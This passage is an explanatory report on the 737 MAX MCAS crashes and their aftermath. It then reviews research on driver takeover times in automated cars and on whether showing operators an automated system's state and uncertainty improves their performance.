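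MCAS was originally designed for extreme manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so in March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. It no longer needed a high g-force to activate, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate shortly after an ordinary take-off.

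### How one sensor could trigger it repeatedly

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they finished trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

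Boeing had previously installed a safer version of MCAS on a military refuelling aircraft, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, pilots had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two "cutout" switches to stop MCAS for good.

Boeing's engineers had noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015 one of them asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. One engineer did not consider this a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Another, asked about faulty readings, wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that no redesign was needed for faulty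 readings. As with the memos before Three Mile Island, these written warnings did not reach the people operating the equipment.

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of the aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated at take-off and continued for the whole flight. The instruments on the two sides of the cockpit also showed different speeds and altitudes.

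After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. The captain cut power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand-operated wheel for the rest of the flight.

In Jakarta the captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cutout switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same fault, without knowing that the switches had worked. The previous crew left this out, but they had no description of MCAS to help them understand what they had seen.

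Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning, 29 October 2018, with the same disagreement between its sensors. MCAS first moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed the nose back up. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have disabled MCAS, but they had no way of knowing this. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

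Indonesia's final report identified nine factors that contributed to the accident, rather than blaming MCAS alone. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes these factors and notes that the disaster also depended on failures that weren't Boeing's. Euronews (2019) lists the main factors as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

### What the Ethiopian Airlines crew had been told

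Boeing's bulletin to airlines on 6 November 2018 and the FAA's emergency directive the next day both dealt with false angle-of-attack readings, but neither mentioned MCAS. In the directive, the FAA warned that the stabiliser might repeatedly push the nose down. It told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command, and to leave the stabiliser's electric trim switched off for the rest of the flight. On 10 November, after airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent a message that named MCAS and explained it.

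By the second crash, airlines had both a procedure and an explanation, but it is less clear how well the crew of flight 302 understood them. The captain had flown more than 5,500 hours on 737s, including 103 on the MAX, but had reportedly not trained in his airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s. In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training manuals were still valid.

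Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly trimmed it back up. When MCAS acted again, he reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, as the directive instructed.

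The switches stopped MCAS but also cut off the pilots' electric trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived.

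| | Lion Air to Jakarta, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Information about MCAS | None in the manuals | None in the manuals | Boeing had explained it to airlines |
| Cutout switches | Off, on, then off until landing | Not used | Off, then apparently on again |
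| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed after 13 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

### Could the pilots have followed the existing procedure?

Boeing argued that pilots already had a remedy in the runaway-stabiliser procedure. They were supposed to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, switch off power to the stabiliser and trim by hand. Since this works whatever is moving the stabiliser, pilots did not need to know about MCAS. The flight to Jakarta supports Boeing's argument, because its crew switched off power to the stabiliser and landed safely.

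Boeing had also relied on this argument when it designed the system. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. On that basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation during normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" rating did not require a second sensor, so the assumption about pilots' reaction time helped determine how many sensors MCAS used. After making MCAS more powerful in 2016, Boeing tested it again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

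In September 2019, the US accident investigator, the NTSB, examined these tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It found that Boeing had moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with a stick shaker and conflicting speed and altitude displays at the same time. The pilots on the three real flights faced all of this, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On flight 302, for example, the captain began trimming about 12 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

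The activations also looked different from a typical runaway. MCAS stopped when pilots trimmed against it but started again later, so each correction appeared to work. The NTSB compared the crews' difficulty to that of the pilots of flight 447, whose alerts did not lead them to the right procedure. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the warnings a failure could produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions. An international panel of aviation authorities had found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

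As early as 2012, Boeing had some evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a simulated runaway during a tight turn, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, recognised and reacted to the problem in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked whether Boeing should design MCAS on the assumption that some pilots would not react in time.

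The House Transportation Committee found this result in six internal documents issued between 2015 and 2018, but found no sign that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. No rule specifically required Boeing to share it. Several employees knew about the result and failed to pass it on, but this alone does not prove that they meant to deceive anyone. A single slow response in an unusual manoeuvre cannot show how often airline pilots would react too late, but it gave Boeing a good reason to run more tests.

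The NTSB's 2019 report does not settle whether the pilots could have saved their aircraft. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. In later comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the second crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Boeing's bulletin had mentioned, for instance, that pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column before switching the trim off.

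The two NTSB positions are compatible. A crew that recognised the problem early, trimmed the aircraft and then cut power to the stabiliser trim motor could have kept control. But a safe design must also allow for crews who take longer to recognise the problem, especially when the same failure sets off several other warnings.

### Oversight, commercial motive or deceit?

Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals on purpose, and its records suggest a commercial motive. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of extra training, without a simulator. In May 2013 someone complained in a company database that every "new buzzword" added costs through changes to manuals and training. Employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, "speed trim", but to keep using its name internally. An email summarising the discussion warned that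 presenting MCAS as new could have "greater certification and training impact". Senior managers did not attend the meeting, but a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

On 30 March 2016, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing's programme leaders had approved the more powerful version of MCAS about three hours earlier. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the change, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

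Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not details of its systems. The principle is reasonable, since an overloaded manual can hide important information, but it does not match the reasons employees recorded in 2013. The House Transportation Committee still found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had intended to deceive or had used poor judgement.

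The MAX was supposed to display a warning, AOA DISAGREE, when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun. The company decided that it did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later update, and told the FAA and most airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

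The original fault was therefore an oversight, but Boeing chose to say nothing after discovering it. Pilots would not have learned about MCAS from the warning, but it might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor after the flight to Jakarta.

Regulators knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had described it to them by name, and FAA staff had seen the final version in test flights. But Boeing did not update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to cover its use at low speeds. The international panel found that separate FAA groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. Poor organisation at Boeing and the FAA explains much of the regulators' incomplete understanding of MCAS.

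The strongest evidence of deceit concerns the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. Prosecutors later charged one of the two, Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's admission does not establish his guilt or show that everyone who worked on MCAS took part in the deception.

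### The redesign and the 2020 certification law

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than any other major regulator. Boeing then removed the features that had made a single faulty reading dangerous. Boeing says MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading and can never move the stabiliser too far for pilots to override it with the column. Boeing also added MCAS to its manuals and training. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator first.

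Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations. If the comparison fails, limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser gives pilots more time. The manuals and training help them recognise what is happening.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The House Transportation Committee (2020) had argued in a fact sheet for an earlier House bill that the single-sensor design broke an FAA requirement and that Boeing had concealed information about the aircraft. But the FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found no breach of the rules, though it did find gaps in what Boeing had told the agency. If that review was right, enforcing the old rules would not have been enough.

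The new law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. Manuals must describe these systems and what pilots should do if one malfunctions. The law also forbids companies from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA.

The FAA still depends on those employees, and pressure on them continued after the law passed. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

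### The criminal case

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken this agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department offered Boeing a new deal that did not require a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. Prosecutors had argued that a trial might end in acquittal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

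The deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor said the deal failed to "secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to block it.

Thirty-one families asked an appeals court to revive the case, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The court ruled against the 31 families on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late. He also argued that an honest account of MCAS would have led to pilot training that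 prevented both crashes. His argument is more plausible for the Lion Air crew than for the Ethiopian crew, whose airline had received Boeing's explanation.

Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that in May 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case and said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The charge remains dismissed, and Boeing has no criminal conviction over MCAS.

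## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. A car that hands control back to its driver relies on a similar assumption about people with much less training. In experiments, drivers who receive an urgent takeover request begin to brake or steer after two to three seconds on average. Some take more than 15 seconds when nothing is urgent, and their steering can stay unsteady for over half a minute.

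### The stages of a takeover

A driver who is reading when the request to take back control comes has to go through several stages, which can overlap. For instance, the driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the problem.

| Stage | How researchers measure it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | First eye movement away from the other task | A request with no sound or vibration |
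| Looking up | First look at the road | A task that needs the eyes |
| Moving hands and feet to the controls | Sensors and video | A phone or tablet in the hand |
| Understanding the scene | Indirectly, through mirror and shoulder checks | Surrounding traffic |
| Acting | First deliberate braking or steering | A choice between braking and changing lanes |
| Driving steadily again | Steering corrections and position in the lane | Distraction before the handover |

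Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the interval between the request, or the event that makes a takeover necessary, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as a stationary vehicle or a stretch of road without lane markings.

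A car can easily detect when a driver touches the wheel, but this is a poor measure of readiness because drivers may grab the wheel in response to the request before they know what is happening on the road. The first steering movement is only a slightly better measure. Some researchers count any movement, while others ignore small ones that may only steady the car, so two studies can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

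### Five or seven seconds of warning

The best-known experiment on time budgets is *Take over!*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013). Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they worked on a visual task, either on a handheld tablet or on the centre console. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road unless it signalled them to take over.

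After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash in the driver's lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. The researchers analysed 28 drivers and left out four who had been paying extra attention to the road.

Drivers given 5 seconds began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds after 3.1. The second group used about half of the extra time before braking and had the other half for the manoeuvre. Most drivers in both groups braked, although the middle lane was empty and they could have steered around the crash. Gold and colleagues took the braking as a sign that the drivers had too little time to decide. Three drivers in the 5-second group were so overloaded that they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

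Most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. Nobody hit another car, because the researchers had left the lane empty. On a busy motorway, changing lanes that quickly without looking could have caused a collision.

A second group drove the same route by hand, without a warning, and manoeuvred much more gently. Even the manual drivers who had 5 seconds reached an average peak acceleration of 2.9 m/s², compared with 5.7 m/s² for the drivers of the automated car who had 7 seconds. This is probably because people who drive by hand already know roughly what is around them. The tone signalled the drivers of the automated car to take over, but didn't indicate what lay ahead or which lane was free.

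The comparison is rough because only five manual drivers remained in the 5-second condition. The experiment also does not show that 7 seconds led to gentler manoeuvres than 5, because the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds.

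The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within an experiment. These comparisons are better evidence of cause than comparisons between experiments, which may differ in many ways.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
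| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Any takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

The large difference between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that occupied hands often delay drivers more than occupied eyes do. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and process the request. They recommend that drivers not hold a device if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

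Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously or become less absorbed in other tasks, which would make up for it.

Drivers took longer to take back control when they had more warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. The longest average takeover time in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign, since people respond fastest when they are already in danger.

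### Takeovers without time pressure

Most of these experiments involved urgent situations, but many real takeovers will be routine, such as when a car reaches its motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at their own pace after either watching the automation or reading a newspaper. These drivers took substantially longer than drivers in earlier research, and those who had been reading were slower and had more varied times. According to *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, the typical (median) driver without time pressure needed 2.1 to 3.5 seconds more than a driver under pressure, depending on what else the driver was doing.

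These results show that designers cannot use a time measured in an emergency as the warning time for a routine exit. A driver who expects to have time to put down the newspaper and check the mirrors may have to rush. The results do not mean that the drivers would have been too slow in an emergency, because nothing required them to hurry.

### How long steering stays unsteady

Drivers regain full control some time after they first act. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examines the minute after automation switched off in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Forty-six experienced drivers completed the study on a simulated motorway with a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h), and the analysis covered 37 of them.

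In the first 10 seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections. The corrections then increased sharply and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the handover. The car's position in its lane followed a similar pattern. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control and around 40 to gain stable control. A car that counted the first touch of the wheel as a completed takeover would treat most of this period as normal driving.

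The 40 seconds is the time steering took to settle, not the time a driver needs to avoid a crash. The drivers faced no sudden hazard during that minute. In Gold's experiment, people braked or changed lanes within a few seconds, though roughly. A driver may be able to make an emergency manoeuvre well before they can drive smoothly, so enough time for the manoeuvre may be too little for smooth driving.

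### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Many cars with partial automation check that the driver is looking at the road or holding the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, found that these checks are not enough. On a test track, drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the drivers had to intervene.

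Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

The crash rate may be higher than it would be on a road, because people on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt, and a driver might reasonably decide that hitting a bag is not serious. The result still shows that looking at a hazard and recognising the need to act are separate steps.

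The loss of feedback that Lee and Seppelt describe in supervisory control may help explain why half an hour of watching has this effect. They add that people tend to trust automation more the longer it performs well, and can come to trust it beyond its abilities.

Driver monitoring is still useful, because a driver who is looking away will probably miss a hazard. A camera can detect whether the driver has looked up, and a sensor can detect hands on the wheel, but neither can confirm that the driver realises the car is not going to brake. Monitoring alone therefore cannot make a driver a reliable backup.

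How a car responds to inattention also matters. In one part of Merat's experiment, the automation switched off whenever a driver looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. About half the drivers learned to avoid this by the third time. But the system handed over control when drivers were distracted, and their eye movements then stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. Their attention to the road was steadier when the automation switched off after a fixed six minutes. A warning before the handover would give distracted drivers time to look back at the road.

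### How far the car travels

At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres per second, and at 130 km/h it covers 36.1. The table multiplies these speeds by three takeover times from the experiments to give the distance travelled. The slow takeover is the longest that *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) reports from a real motorway.

| | Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
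|---|---|---|---|
| Typical takeover | 2.72 seconds | 45 metres | 98 metres |
| Slow takeover | 15.41 seconds | 257 metres | 556 metres |
| Until steering settles | About 40 seconds | About 670 metres | About 1,440 metres |

The first two distances cover only the car's travel before the driver takes over. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs about another 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 93 metres from 130 km/h.

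The car may keep steering itself over this distance while it waits for the driver, but it must recognise at least this far ahead that it will need help. This is easy for a motorway exit, which is on the map, but may be impossible for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, a typical driver would start to brake only when the car had almost reached it, so the car has to handle such an emergency itself.

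The slow driver in the table was not in an emergency and had been told to take over only when it felt safe. Someone facing a crash would probably respond faster, unless they were asleep or did not notice the request.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Takeover times include many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones, so the average doesn't show whether every driver would respond in time. An average of 2.72 seconds could describe a group in which everybody responds after about three seconds, or one in which most people respond after two and a few after 15. With a time budget of 7 seconds, only the first group would be safe.

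Rare failures add up when many people use a system. If the cars in a country issued a million takeover requests a day, a time budget long enough for 95% of them would leave 50,000 late responses a day, and one long enough for 99.999% would leave ten. Many of these would not end in a crash, especially if the car can stop safely on its own, but the number of late responses can't be calculated from the average response time alone.

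Neville Stanton told policymakers in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers should accommodate the full range of response times. Eriksson and colleagues suggest designing for drivers between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as designers often do for body size. This is better than designing for the average, but it would still leave one driver in 20 responding too late to a takeover request, which is a much bigger problem than a seat that does not fit one person in 20.

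Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the average gives some indication of how long the slowest drivers take. But it can't be used to estimate how often a driver falls asleep, for example. Some experiments also left out the slowest cases, because a driver who never responded before the simulated collision had no takeover time to include. The published averages from those experiments were therefore too low.

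### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies took place in real cars. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous event exactly and safely, but participants know they cannot be injured, so they may respond more slowly or take more interest in the other task than they would on a road.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the two settings by having 26 people drive in a simulator and 12 others drive a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on, on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. Every 30 to 45 seconds, in non-urgent conditions, a voice and a display asked the drivers in both groups to resume control or told them that automation was available.

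| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Fastest takeover | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Median takeover | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

The motorway drivers were faster, but the real road may not be the only reason. They had completed extra driver training, and a safety driver sat beside them. They could also take over with the pedals, the steering wheel or a stalk next to it, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button. Because Autopilot required them to supervise it, their times do not show how quickly someone would respond after reading or watching a film.

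Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, even if the exact times differ from those on the road. They base this on a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road. However, they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, which almost guarantees a high correlation. The result shows that both settings produced many quick responses and a few slow ones. The study did not vary conditions such as handheld phone use, so it is not evidence that a phone would delay drivers equally in both settings.

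Experiments of this kind also give people an unusual amount of practice. The drivers in this study took over about 12 times in 20 minutes. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people went through more than one condition, and the second takeover was about one second faster than the first. An owner might use an automated car for months before the first urgent request. An hour in a simulator cannot reproduce the trust, boredom or loss of practice that may develop over those months.

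For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend any general time budget as safe, although regulators who permit handovers must choose one. They thought engineers should put less effort into new kinds of takeover request and more into giving drivers enough time, using sensors with longer range and hazard warnings sent between cars.

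## Do people perform better when the automation tells them more?

The accidents suggest giving the people in charge more information, and this sometimes helps. In a driving simulator, people who could see how uncertain their car was took over more safely, and in several recent experiments people made better use of a machine's advice when they knew more about its reasoning. But other experiments found little or no benefit, and every extra display takes attention away from what the person already has to watch.

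An automated system can disclose four different things:

- its state, such as the mode it is in or the position of a valve
- its reasons, such as the disagreement between sensors that made an autopilot disconnect
- its confidence, meaning an estimate of how likely it is to be right or to cope in the present case
- its next action, such as levelling off at 5,000 feet

Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. For instance, a driver can know that the car is steering itself without knowing that its camera can barely detect the lane markings.

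Researchers call this kind of disclosure transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, write that designers expect it to help people understand automation better, rely on it more effectively and trust it more appropriately. In fields such as the remote control of robots, however, "transparent" means nearly the opposite and describes a system that works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, argue that Boeing designed MCAS on the 737 MAX to be transparent in this second sense.

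### Showing drivers how uncertain the car is

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, summarises two experiments from 2013 that gave drivers a display of their automated car's uncertainty. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear, and drivers who saw it kept a larger safety margin against collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer than drivers without them looking away from the road and doing other things, but they took over faster.

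Kunze and colleagues then tested a more detailed display on 34 people and measured its drawbacks as well as its benefits. A simulated car with conditional automation drove along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Fog came and went, reducing visibility from about 1,000 metres to 91 metres at its thickest.

One group had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which quickened from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other group had no such display. At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car asked the drivers to take over when it was 7 seconds from a stopped vehicle and another vehicle was passing on the right.

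| Average result | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver's first input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds (difference not significant) |

Time to collision is how long it would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. The drivers with the heartbeat therefore didn't come as close to crashing and swerved less sharply, but they did not react significantly faster. This fits the earlier finding that the time to a driver's first action is a poor measure of readiness. The benefit probably came from what the drivers did before the request. They spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road during the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request than during the 40 seconds of clear air before the fog. The other group's attention to the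 road hardly changed.

The heartbeat also improved situation awareness, or knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. When the researchers froze the simulation partway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic, the drivers with the heartbeat gave more correct answers. They also reported trusting the car less as the fog thickened, while the other group's trust did not vary with the fog.

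Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but the display also showed its users that the fog affected the car, whose laser sensors work less reliably in such weather. The researchers had explained the heartbeat beforehand, so some of the effect may have come from that explanation.

The display had drawbacks too. Drivers who had it completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air, and said the drive took more effort. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues cite an experiment by Large and colleagues (2017) in which people who watched an uncertainty display for a long time missed some of its changes. A car's owner might stop checking such a display altogether after a few uneventful months.

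With an uncertainty display, Helldin's drivers could do more on other tasks, while Kunze's did less. The two studies also differed on whether the display sped up takeovers. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task may have kept both of their groups alert, which would leave less room for the display to make takeovers faster.

In Kunze's experiment, the car needed help when the displayed uncertainty was highest. The experiment did not test a failure while the display showed low uncertainty. A system calculates its confidence from its own data, and an error it cannot detect may leave that confidence high. In two of the incidents that BEA compared with flight 447, for example, two airspeed readings agreed although both were wrong. If that happened in a car, drivers who look away for longer when the display shows low uncertainty would be poorly prepared to take over.

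### Results from control rooms

Nuclear operators supervise far more equipment than a driver does. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Ecological displays show separate readings and also the physical relationships that govern a process, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a system. The displays gave the operators a marked advantage on some kinds of task.

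The crew at Three Mile Island lacked information like a water balance, although the display would have needed sensors that could measure the leak. This experiment supports better displays of the plant's state, but it doesn't show that operators benefit from seeing an automated system's reasoning.

Much of the research on showing people the automation's reasoning uses a model called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, which Chen and colleagues developed for military command and control. The first level shows what the automation is trying to do, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen. If the model is right, people should perform better as designers add levels. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the evidence for this unconvincing.

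| Measure | Results |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, but did not consistently follow the predicted trend across levels |
| Workload | Often weak or non-significant effects; in one experiment, large effects on only some aspects of workload |
| Trust | Convincing effects in some cases, but limited to parts of the data in others |
| Situation awareness | Several small improvements in one experiment, no effect in another, and no measurements in three publications |

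Poorly designed displays may explain some of the disappointing results. Skraaning and colleagues point out that designers interpreted the model's levels differently and sometimes put the same information at more than one level. An experiment that finds no difference between two levels is hard to interpret if the displays did not separate them properly. The same problem makes the positive results harder to apply elsewhere.

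Broader reviews also reach cautious conclusions. Rajabiyazdi, then at the University of Toronto, statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because useful displays and distracting ones can cancel out in an average. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, reviewed transparency's effects on performance, response time, situation awareness and workload. It found that some transparency seemed to help operators but too much could make them perform worse, and the studies did not clearly show how much was enough.

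Better situation awareness does not guarantee better performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. An operator may understand the situation and still lack the time or skill to act.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from twenty years of realistic simulator studies that general models of how people work with automation were little help in predicting how well operators would perform. They preferred to build prototypes and test them in realistic work. On this view, a display's success in helping a driver in fog would be a reason to test a similar one in a control room before deciding whether to install it.

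### Recent experiments on ships and uncrewed vehicles

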